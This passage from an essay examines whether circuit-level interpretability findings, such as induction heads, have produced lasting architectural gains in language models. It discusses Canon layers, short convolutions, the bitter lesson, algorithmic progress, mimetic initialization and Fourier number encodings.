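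Simple recall also explains only part of Canon's benefit. Allen-Zhu calls the A-and-B example "only illustrative". When he put Canon in the first layer alone, which is enough for recall, the model got only a small fraction of the improvement on chains of several links. Most of the improvement came from Canon in later layers, where it seems to help the model learn one link first, then two, and so on. Canon gave large gains even with fixed random weights. The circuit suggested the right kind of operation, but a literal copy would have been a poor design, because using one number per neighbour for the whole vector, as a smeared key does, could make a model worse.

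### Does the gain survive at scale?

Small models often benefit from changes that do nothing for large ones. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested Canon in 64 training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. He had released the code and results by December 2025 and finished the manuscript later.

Sixteen of the runs compared Llama, a standard transformer design, with and without Canon. At 8 billion weights, Canon raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, from 60.6 to 62.4 per cent. The model with Canon reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28 per cent fewer tokens. The reduction was about 32 per cent at 3 billion weights and 25 per cent at 1.3 billion, so it showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew. In every setting, the worst run with Canon had a higher average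 score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without it.

This is a capability gain. Canon adds less than 0.1 per cent to the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model. It slows each training step by about 13 per cent in a simple implementation and 2 to 3 per cent in an optimised one. If the optimised figure holds at this size, training on 28 per cent fewer tokens takes about 26 per cent less time. The models with Canon also used a reduced form of position encoding, so some of the gain may come from that.

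In a smaller experiment, with models of 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a common budget for academic research, the difference between models with and without Canon was generally smaller than the difference between two runs that started from different random weights. So a university group that derived a good change from a circuit in 2022 and tested it at this scale could easily have concluded that it did nothing. Allen-Zhu could see the gain only with at least ten times as many tokens and better data, and he can't tell which of the two made the difference. One run at 8 billion weights cost about $100,000. The 64 runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or roughly $3 million at the same price.

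Two much larger models released in 2026 contain short convolutions. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion weights and applies them to keys and values. Marin 535B-A23B has 535 billion weights and applies them to keys, where Olsson and colleagues applied smearing. Both models also apply them to the outputs of the attention heads and perceptrons. Short convolutions now look more likely to pass Chan's test of whether a change persists with scale. However, adoption by two developers doesn't measure how much the layers help, and neither case shows where the developers got the idea.

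Allen-Zhu's other 48 runs compared three descendants of H3, designs that carry a running summary. Each already had a short convolution in one place, and Allen-Zhu added Canon in three more. The simplest design, gated linear attention, improved enough to come within 0.3 points of the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet on the benchmark average, while Mamba's second version gained little. In the earlier small-scale tests, removing the built-in convolution from Mamba's second version had reduced it to the level of gated linear attention. Allen-Zhu infers that much of the extra machinery in the newer designs does the same job as mixing neighbouring tokens. If that is right, the component closest to the induction head accounts for much of the progress that people have credited to more sophisticated ideas.

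### What the convolution does inside the models

A designer can borrow an idea from a circuit without the resulting network using it as intended. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, checked this by training small two-layer models on associative recall and then intervening on their activations. Potts is one of the co-authors. Each example had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The best version of each design gave the right answer the following average probability:

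| Design | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% |
| Based | 98.9% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.8% |

H3, the design most explicitly inspired by induction heads, did worst in this list. The models were tiny and the task was hard, so the result doesn't mean that H3 can't recall anything. But it shows that a network inspired by a circuit can't necessarily do what the circuit does.

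To find out how the successful models worked, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in the list that matched the final query, which made the models answer incorrectly. They then restored the original activation at one position at a time, between the first and second layers. In transformers and in Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes little compute, restoring the activation at the paired value's position recovered the correct answer. The first layer had evidently moved information about the key to that position, as an induction head requires. In Mamba, the answer recovered only when they restored the activation at the final query's position, so the first layer had usually done the whole lookup by itself.

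Mamba's short convolution, which normally covers four tokens, turned out to be essential. When Arora and colleagues shortened it to three or two tokens, Mamba could still learn the task, but with one token, or with no convolution, it failed completely. Two tokens is the shortest length that gives the convolution access to the previous token. In the first layer, they found that the convolution usually moves information about a key and its value to the position of the next key, and the rest of the layer can retrieve it from there. This is an unusual place to store the pair, but Mamba follows the same two steps as an induction head, first associating the key with its value and then retrieving the value.

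The convolution is not enough on its own, since Hyena has one and still did badly. Allen-Zhu found a similar limit in much larger models without attention, all of which had a short convolution. He scattered five people's birth years through unrelated text and asked for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter model without attention answered correctly 68 per cent of the time, while transformers of that size stayed above 97 per cent.

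The convolution is not always necessary either. In a second task, Arora and colleagues generated the sequences from a small grammar, so that a key and its value could be any distance apart. Without its convolution, Mamba learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's and scored 93.4 per cent, slightly better than Based but worse than Mamba with the convolution. Real text contains both adjacent and separated pairs, so the simple recall task probably overstates how much a language model depends on the convolution.

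### What knowing the circuit added

Associative recall, the test that guided these designs, came from outside circuit research. Arora and colleagues trace it to 2014 work on recurrent networks, and anyone who ran it on an early state space model could see the model fail. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a sceptical essay, makes a similar point about induction heads, which is that researchers noticed models' sudden improvement at copying by measuring the loss and asking models to repeat random tokens, and neither measurement requires knowledge of a circuit.

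The circuit did help show what to add, which a failed test alone could not do. It identified the missing ingredient as information about the previous token, and the smeared-key experiment showed that supplying it was enough for in-context learning to form in a single layer. Primer's search had found that a convolution helped, but not why it helped, and the search also turned up changes that did nothing. From Primer alone, a designer working on a state space model would have had little reason to borrow the convolution in particular, especially since the squaring mattered more. Knowing the circuit gave H3's designers a small set of things to try.

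Allen-Zhu's reasoning suggests that researchers could have reached the same guidance with less work. The reasoning uses only the rule that a token can't see later tokens, which every transformer designer knew. But he wrote it down in 2025, when induction heads were already familiar, and explanations usually look easier after someone has found them. Once researchers had the basic idea, they used synthetic tasks and large training runs to work out most of the details that made it valuable. These included how many tokens to mix, how to weight them and where in the network to do it.

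The dates allow a rough estimate of how much longer models that carry a running summary would have waited for this component without circuit research. H3 appeared in December 2022 and the RWKV paper in May 2023. If the RWKV team found token shift independently of circuit research, these models would have had nearly the same component at most five months later. If the team borrowed it, the delay could have been longer, though probably not by many years, since Primer's convolution was already public and designers were already testing recall. Circuit research deserves less credit for improving ordinary transformers, because So and colleagues had added the convolution to them before anyone had described the circuit.

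## Does scale wipe out the advantage of insight?

Engineers may rarely need to know how a network works if a bigger network soon outperforms whatever they build with that knowledge. This explanation draws on a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The essay is about human knowledge in AI generally and doesn't mention circuits.

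### Sutton's two claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods using a lot of computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He argued that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes adding expert knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. But far more computation soon becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

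The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into encoding knowledge of the game, which became irrelevant once programs used search and learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features did much better.

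Sutton argues that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". His reasons are that it complicates a method in ways that make extra computation less useful, and that it takes up time researchers could have spent on methods that scale. This describes an early lead that shrinks and then becomes a handicap. A change that never helped doesn't fit this pattern, and neither does one that saves the same share of compute at every size.

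In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Lawrence Chan applied Sutton's bitter lesson to circuits to explain why advances credited to interpretability hadn't lasted. He wrote that it "applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks". The best argument for this is that a circuit is the solution that one network of one size happened to learn. Building it into a larger network trained on more data may keep that network from finding a better solution. Sutton's essay also supports this reading. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only the methods that make discoveries, not the discoveries.

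Scale may wipe out the advantage of almost all attempts to improve neural networks through insight, but the few exceptions matter more than all the rest. They are attention, residual connections (the running sum to which each layer adds), better ways of encoding position, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to keep its numbers in a manageable range. Together they make up most of what distinguishes a transformer from a plain stack of layers.

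### Do gains shrink as models grow?

Whether an improvement fades depends on how the loss of each design falls with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is a·C^(−α) for a new design trained with compute C, and b·C^(−β) for the old one. The old design matches the new one when it has compute C′ such that b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α), which gives

C′/C = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the new design saves the same share of compute at every scale. If α is smaller than β, the advantage shrinks and eventually reverses, as Sutton would predict. If α is larger, the advantage grows. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, for example, it grows tenfold when compute increases 10,000-fold.

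The best-known test of changes to the transformer can't distinguish these cases, because its main comparison used a single model size. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retrained more than 40 published modifications in one shared codebase, using models of about 220 million weights. Only about five gave a meaningful improvement. To check whether poor tuning was to blame, they tried 25 settings for one of the designs, and 23 still did worse than the ordinary transformer. Most of the modifications showed no lead at all once somebody else had implemented them, so there was no early lead to lose. This is evidence against Sutton's claim that building something in always helps at first, but it barely tests his claim that the help runs out.

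A team at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained 19 modified transformers and an unmodified one, each with 1.2 billion weights, on the same 23 billion tokens. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks and ran the unmodified design three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications appeared to help, six did harm and seven made no detectable difference. In 19 comparisons, some modifications will look good by chance, and only two of the six improvements remained after a correction for this.

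They then trained some of the designs with 3 billion weights. HybridNorm, one of the two surviving designs, broke down in all three training attempts. This is close to what Sutton described, where an advantage at one size becomes an obstacle at the next. HybridNorm rescales vectors after each perceptron, and researchers had known since 2020 that this arrangement lets activations grow out of control in deep networks. The problem appeared in the 28-layer model but not in the 24-layer one.

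The other results at 3 billion weights suggest the opposite. All seven of the promising modifications that finished training still beat the unmodified transformer, and their average lead rose from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Some of that rise may be luck, because Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified 3-billion-weight model only once, and a poor run would exaggerate all seven leads. One of the seven was the squaring operation from Primer, the design that Google's evolutionary search produced.

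Softpick was the only modification to pass the stricter test and hold up at 3 billion weights, and it came from studying an internal regularity. Attention heads with nothing to match tend to attend to the first token, because their shares of attention have to sum to one. To remove this pattern, Softpick subtracts 1/n from each share, where n is the number of positions, and sets any negative result to zero, so a head can attend to nothing. This result is only mildly encouraging for people who study the inside of networks. Softpick's lead barely changed between the two sizes, and another design meant to remove the same pattern made no detectable difference at 1.2 billion weights.

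The list of failures may also include ideas that help. Allen-Zhu couldn't reliably detect the benefit of Canon layers with 100 billion training tokens, and Zhao and colleagues used less than a quarter of that, so they could have missed similar gains.

The clearest case of a shrinking advantage is the optimizer, the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. The standard one, AdamW, scales the step for each weight separately, while newer ones such as Muon treat a whole matrix of weights as a unit. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which were supposed to make training up to twice as fast. They tuned each optimizer separately and calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

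Much of the claimed advantage of alternatives to AdamW came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting AdamW's step size alone made it almost twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast on models with 130 million weights and 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extended this trend and predicted that Muon, one of the alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

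Muon contains no human knowledge about language. It is a general method for learning, which is what Sutton recommends. So a gain can fade with size, as in the bitter lesson, for reasons unrelated to built-in knowledge. The trend is also not settled, because Wen and colleagues tested no model above 1.2 billion weights and found that the speedup grew when a model of fixed size trained on more data. The Chinese company Moonshot had already used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a much larger model.

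The largest gain on record, from the switch to transformers, grows with scale. Most earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and update a running memory. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Attention is additional structure in Chan's sense, and it became more valuable as developers got more compute. Canon's saving held steady up to 8 billion weights, so the short convolution hasn't followed Sutton's pattern either.

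### Does scale do most of the work?

The bitter lesson would still explain a lot if nearly all progress came from bigger training runs, because then no kind of insight would have contributed much. AI researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for gains that extra compute can't explain, much as economists attribute to technological progress the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain.

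*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so scale contributed more than algorithms, though algorithms also contributed a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a faster reduction from algorithms, about sixfold a year.

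These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates that all show costs halving every six to eight months. It argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because two of them measure the cost of training a model and the third measures the cost of running one.

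Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. Position encodings and activation functions (the simple functions inside the perceptrons) made small differences. Normalisation and the choice of optimizer mattered more, but each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Going from an LSTM to a fully modern transformer cut compute by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

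Most of the missing progress appeared only when they extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, which was on trend for a notable model in 2023, though well short of the largest training runs:

| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× |
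| Total | about 3,360× |

The savings multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, the top two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88 per cent. The extrapolation is very long, starting from networks with fewer than 30 million weights, and it depends on how steeply the LSTM's loss falls. The two changes still got most of the credit when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by a quarter either way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found almost no sign of changing exponents, but they fitted formulas to published models that differed in many ways at once. That makes such a change hard to see, so even a small controlled comparison is better evidence.

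If this is right, asking whether scale or insight did more of the work has no single answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the point with an extreme model in which A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) · T

With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100 and doubling A changes nothing, but raising T to 1,000 lifts capability to 100,000, and doubling A then doubles it. In such a world, clever ideas would succeed only for people with a lot of compute. The same paper adds that algorithms may work better at large scale because developers were expecting more compute and picked ideas to suit it. Nobody knows what they would have found if compute had stayed scarce.

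### Progress in algorithms without understanding

People inside the leading companies weigh scale and insight differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the scale-first view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many techniques in modern AI are "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that comes from a simpler and less interpretable process, training a large network to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered him a month later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

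IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures that support Kaplan. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149).

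Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning after the initial training, when developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. This is an advance in algorithms, but it hardly contradicts Sutton, who names learning as one of the two methods that can make use of unlimited computation. The extra training also uses compute, so the difference isn't purely a gain in capability for the same compute. Kaplan's statement is evidence that bigger training runs don't explain everything, but it isn't evidence against Sutton's preference for general methods over built-in knowledge.

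Algorithmic progress isn't evidence for mechanistic interpretability either, because it includes anything other than compute that makes models better, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Much of it may not involve the network at all. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared two kinds of improvement made between 2019 and 2025. One replaced GPT-2's design and training recipe with a modern one. The other replaced a small collection of web pages linked from Reddit with a far larger one that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. The better data gave the larger gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models was unimportant. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case but reports bigger changes to architectures and optimizers since 2024.

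The most recent acceleration is hard to credit to an understanding of circuits for a different reason. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report on an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that the main cause was AI helping with the research. But we can't tell from the speed of progress whether AI agents are studying mechanisms or trying thousands of variants and keeping the best.

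So better ideas have still improved models a great deal alongside scale, mostly through better data, better training and a few large changes of architecture. Circuit research has contributed much less than these, and the bitter lesson doesn't explain why.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the network

In reply to people who use the bitter lesson against interpretability, Potts argues that changes based on interpretability need not be the customised kind that Sutton warns about. The speech researchers of the 1970s built in what they knew about the task, such as how the vocal tract makes sounds. Someone who studies a network learns where it succeeds and fails, and can fix the failures without adding any knowledge of speech or chess. His example is how transformers encode word order.

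An attention head's comparison of queries with keys doesn't by itself reflect how far apart the tokens are, so early transformers needed a label for each position. Making a model bigger didn't give it more labels. GPT-2 had 1,024, and a model ten times the size, trained on passages of the same length, would still have none for position 1,025. Developers could train on longer passages, but the model would have to learn each new label separately, and attention on long passages takes a lot of compute.

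Rotary encoding, now the usual method, puts the position into the comparison itself. It treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs, each pair being an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a query arrow of length |q| starts at angle a and sits at position m, and a key arrow of length |k| starts at angle b and sits at position n. After turning by m·θ and n·θ, they contribute to the score

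|q| · |k| · cos(a − b + (m − n)·θ)

The positions appear only as the difference m − n. A head that has learned to attend to the previous token, as the induction circuit requires, can therefore use the same weights to do so at position 5 and position 5,000. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, which lets heads pick out both short and long distances. Very long texts still contain distances that did not occur in training, so developers usually slow the rotation and train the model a little more on longer passages.

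The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families all use rotary encoding, as Zhao and colleagues note, so it has survived scaling. Gundlach and colleagues found that better position encodings save only a small share of compute, about the same at each size they tested. That doesn't contradict Potts, because their study measured the compute needed to reach a given loss, which doesn't capture the ability to read much longer texts that Potts values.

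The example is weaker as a defence of circuit research, since nobody needed to trace a circuit to see that position 1,025 had no label. It also blurs his distinction, because the idea that distance matters more than absolute position is partly knowledge about language. A phrase means much the same on page 1 as on page 40. Sutton's essay is inconsistent about such cases. It includes symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, but it also says that modern vision networks succeed with only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are symmetries.

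Findings about a small network can also fail to hold for larger ones. The oversized positions that Wang deleted supported copying in GPT-2 small but not in GPT-2 large, so an engineer who based a design on the small model would have been wrong about the large one. The practical result is the same as in the bitter lesson, though this isn't quite an example of it because no human preconception is involved.

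### Which circuit-based changes are at risk?

Whether an insight still helps at scale depends mostly on how much the resulting change leaves to be learned in training. The riskiest change would be to build a known circuit into a network as a fixed part, such as an attention head that always copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. This would probably help a small model, but a large model has to learn when copying is a bad idea, and a fixed head can't learn that.

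Adding a route for information is much safer. A short convolution lets neighbouring tokens mix, but its weights are learned, and training can set them close to zero if mixing doesn't help. The only drawback then is that each training step is slightly slower. Sutton also counts convolution among the few things that modern vision networks kept. His argument gives little reason to expect this kind of change to become an obstacle.

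State space models such as H3 are riskier. Their designers removed attention, a general mechanism for looking anything up, and used what they knew about recall to decide what a replacement that needs less compute should be able to do. This works as long as the known circuit covers most of what attention was doing. Allen-Zhu's birth-year test suggests that it doesn't, and developers of large models have mostly kept some attention alongside the more efficient layers. The bitter lesson applies fairly well here, although the designers wanted to save compute on long texts, not to teach the model anything.

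Changes that remove an obstacle, as rotary encoding did, fit Sutton's argument because they let a general method use more compute. The same goes for using knowledge of a network to choose its training data. Both approaches can fail, but not because they build in too much human knowledge.

The record doesn't support the bitter lesson as an explanation for the short list of gains. If knowledge of circuits were like chess knowledge, there should be many changes that improved small models and then stopped working on large ones. Instead, there are few recorded attempts of any kind, and the benefit of the best-studied one, the short convolution, became easier to detect as training runs got longer.

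## Do circuits only describe what training already finds?

Researchers find circuits in networks that already work, which may be why building those circuits into new networks so rarely improves them.

### The argument and its weak step

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Researchers read a circuit off a trained network.
2. That network already has whatever ability the circuit provides.
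3. Training another network on similar data will produce a similar circuit.
4. Building the circuit in by hand therefore gives the new network nothing that it would not have had anyway.

The argument depends on training finding the circuit again, and there is decent evidence that it often does. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in models of many sizes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour. They cite work in which a network's broad mechanisms stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training, although the neurons involved changed. They also cite cases in which the mechanisms themselves differed between runs.

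Even so, training may find a circuit late, find a poor version of it, or not find it at all. One-layer transformers, for example, acquire little in-context learning without an architectural change such as smeared keys.

Waiting for a circuit to form may lengthen training very little. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens. In a training run of 1 trillion tokens, a network that started with perfect induction heads would save about 0.5 per cent of its training, if skipping the wait were the only benefit. With Canon layers, Allen-Zhu needed about 28 per cent fewer tokens at 8 billion weights, so the layers must be doing much more than supplying a familiar circuit early.

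Induction heads could take longer to emerge when models train on longer texts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simple two-layer transformer that learns to match items with labels. They proved that, under idealised conditions, its weights can move in only 19 directions during training, however large the model is. An induction head needs three of these, one for each step of the circuit. With some further assumptions, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the text's length. If real models behaved the same way, making texts four times as long would increase the wait from 5 billion tokens to 80 billion, or 8 per cent of the trillion-token run. Developers could avoid much of this wait by training on shorter texts first.

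Muşat and colleagues also tried holding the other 16 directions at zero, so that the network could learn only an induction head. The head emerged only slightly sooner. Specifying the circuit in advance saved little time because most of the time went into learning that circuit.

If the argument is right, giving a network known structure at the start should speed up learning without changing where the network ends up, and the benefit should shrink as data and compute grow. This applies most clearly to structure that training could reach by itself by adjusting the weights. Gradient descent can't change the order of the layers or how software splits text into tokens, so the argument is much weaker for changes like these.

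### Starting from the weights that training tends to produce

The most direct test is to give a new network starting weights that resemble a trained one's. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) tried this with vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and treat each square as a token.

They noticed two patterns in the weights of trained vision transformers. Multiplying a head's query weights by its key weights often gave something close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying the value weights by the weights that produce the layer's output gave something closer to minus the identity. Trockman and Kolter therefore chose starting weights such that

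query weights × key weights ≈ 0.7 · Z₁ + 0.7 · I

value weights × output weights ≈ 0.4 · Z₂ − 0.4 · I

where I is the identity matrix and Z₁ and Z₂ are random noise. The first formula makes queries match keys from similar vectors, so each square attends mainly to itself and, because the vectors include position information, to its neighbours. Trockman and Kolter could only suggest reasons why the minus sign in the second one helps. The method requires no extra training and almost no compute. It is based on an internal regularity, not a circuit.

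They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures, and on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. These are the results for a small vision transformer:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy with ordinary start | Accuracy with mimetic start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 passes through the data | 86.1% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, 150 passes, simple recipe | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet, 300 passes, stronger recipe | 72.1% | 72.7% |

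The gain ranged from 3 to 8 percentage points across ten model shapes on CIFAR-10. The two formulas helped about as much as copying trained weights. In one model, the formulas gave 91.4 per cent accuracy, and copying the attention weights from a network trained on ImageNet gave 91.2 per cent.

The ImageNet results fit the argument well. The gain from a mimetic start fell from 4.1 points to 0.6 with the longer and stronger training recipe, and an ordinary start with that recipe did slightly better than a mimetic start with the simple one. Better training could provide most of what the known structure provided. But the gain did not reliably shrink with more data. Trockman and Kolter trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and expected the smallest to benefit most, which didn't happen.

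Mimetic initialization improved language models only slightly. When Trockman and Kolter used the patterns from vision transformers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 28.87 to 28.21. GPT-2's weights show a different and often opposite pattern, and copying part of it brought no improvement. If mimetic initialization worked by giving a network what it would eventually learn, copying GPT-2's pattern should have worked better.

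A later version for perceptrons fits the argument much better. In *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, Trockman and Kolter (2026) trained about 10,000 tiny image classifiers and compared their weights. The weights in a perceptron's first layer tended to share a nonzero average within rows or columns, and they imitated this by adding one small constant to every starting weight. This made a small image classifier noticeably more accurate after 10 or 20 passes through the data, but the advantage had mostly gone by 50. Earlier mimetic methods for convolution and attention kept their advantage in the same experiments. On ImageNet, a model with 22 million weights reached 68.8 per cent accuracy with the new method and 68.4 per cent without it.

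State space models gained the most. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) studied why Mamba was so bad at copying text. When they replaced one of its eight layers with attention, the model copied perfectly. They then set the starting weights of Mamba's own layers so that those layers would act more like the attention layer.

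Trockman and colleagues mainly changed how quickly the model forgets, which depends on A, the share of the old summary it keeps at each step. If A is 0.9, a token from 50 steps back keeps about 0.5 per cent of its original weight in the summary, and if A is 0.999, it keeps about 95 per cent. They started A close to 1. They also made the weights for storing and reading tokens similar to each other, so that a token would tend to retrieve others like it.

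A four-layer Mamba then learned to copy strings with reasonable accuracy within a few hundred training steps, including strings twice as long as those it had trained on. Earlier researchers had needed tens of thousands of steps. In Mamba's second version, a summary of size 32 with the new start did about as well as one of size 512 with the ordinary start. Models with the new start learned to copy strings of about 4,000 characters, while those with the ordinary start had trouble with 1,000.

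This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that the end point won't change. The runs normally lasted only 5,000 steps, so models that learned more slowly may have needed more time. Trockman and colleagues also took a Mamba with 130 million weights, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on copying. It did about as well as a new model with the mimetic start. In a larger trained Mamba, they found layers that already had slow forgetting and similar weights for storing and reading. So a developer who trains on enough text gets this structure anyway.

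Mimetic initialization could still help researchers who choose between designs by testing small versions. If a small Mamba can't copy because it hasn't had time to learn how, researchers may reject a design that would have worked at full size. None of the three papers on mimetic initialization trained a large language model, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain at scale.

### Writing numbers the way networks do

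Mimetic initialization copies patterns whose purpose is often unclear. Research on arithmetic is a better test because researchers worked out what the structure does before building it into a network.

*Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that language models represent numbers in a way that resembles the hands of several clocks. A hand with period T shows the number x as the point

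(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

A hand with period 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it shows the last digit. To add 7 and 5, the hand turns by seven tenths of a circle and then by five tenths, which leaves it at two tenths, and 2 is the last digit of 12. Slower hands show a number's rough size. In the models that Zhou and colleagues studied, attention layers mainly used the faster hands, for instance to compute whether the answer was even or odd.

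Networks trained only on addition problems, starting from random weights, used only low-frequency features, which vary slowly as a number increases, and were less accurate. Giving such a network the number embeddings (the vectors that represent number tokens) from a model trained on text fixed the problem. Training therefore doesn't always find the useful structure, even for a task as simple as addition. But the missing structure came from ordinary training on text, which every developer of a language model already does.

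The same researchers, with one more colleague, then built the clock hands in directly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, turned each number into a single token with one hand per digit, using periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Standard tokenizers split long numbers into several pieces, which the network has to put back together. On the addition of six-digit decimals, a network with FoNE reached 99 per cent accuracy after 6,400 training examples, while the usual methods needed 409,600. In another comparison, the final accuracies were:

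| How the model receives numbers | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE, one token per number | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3's usual tokens | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% |

The network that received one digit at a time nearly caught up on addition and subtraction, so the built-in structure mostly reduced the amount of training data needed for those tasks. That network remained far behind on multiplication. FoNE also cut the time for each pass through the addition data from nearly 12 minutes to a little over 3.

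FoNE's designers learned something from the circuit research that they might not have guessed. A simpler idea is to put each digit in its own coordinate, so that 567 becomes [5, 6, 7]. This reached at best 99.3 per cent accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six passes. The designers didn't copy the components with periods of 2 and 5 that trained models also have, and adding them to FoNE made almost no difference.

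Clock hands are poorly suited to some other calculations. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) retested FoNE in small language models that had to learn text, comparisons and arithmetic together, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. The earlier result came from networks that practised multiplying much shorter numbers, so the two findings don't conflict.

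Kreitner and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. To add two numbers, a network can turn each clock hand separately. To multiply them, it has to convert the hands back into digits, multiply the digits, carry, and convert the result into hands again. Their method, BitTokens, represents a number with the 64 binary digits that ordinary computers use to store decimals, along with the binary digits of the number's reciprocal. It performed almost perfectly on comparisons and on all four basic operations. They took the format from computer engineering, and it did better than the methods copied from a trained network.

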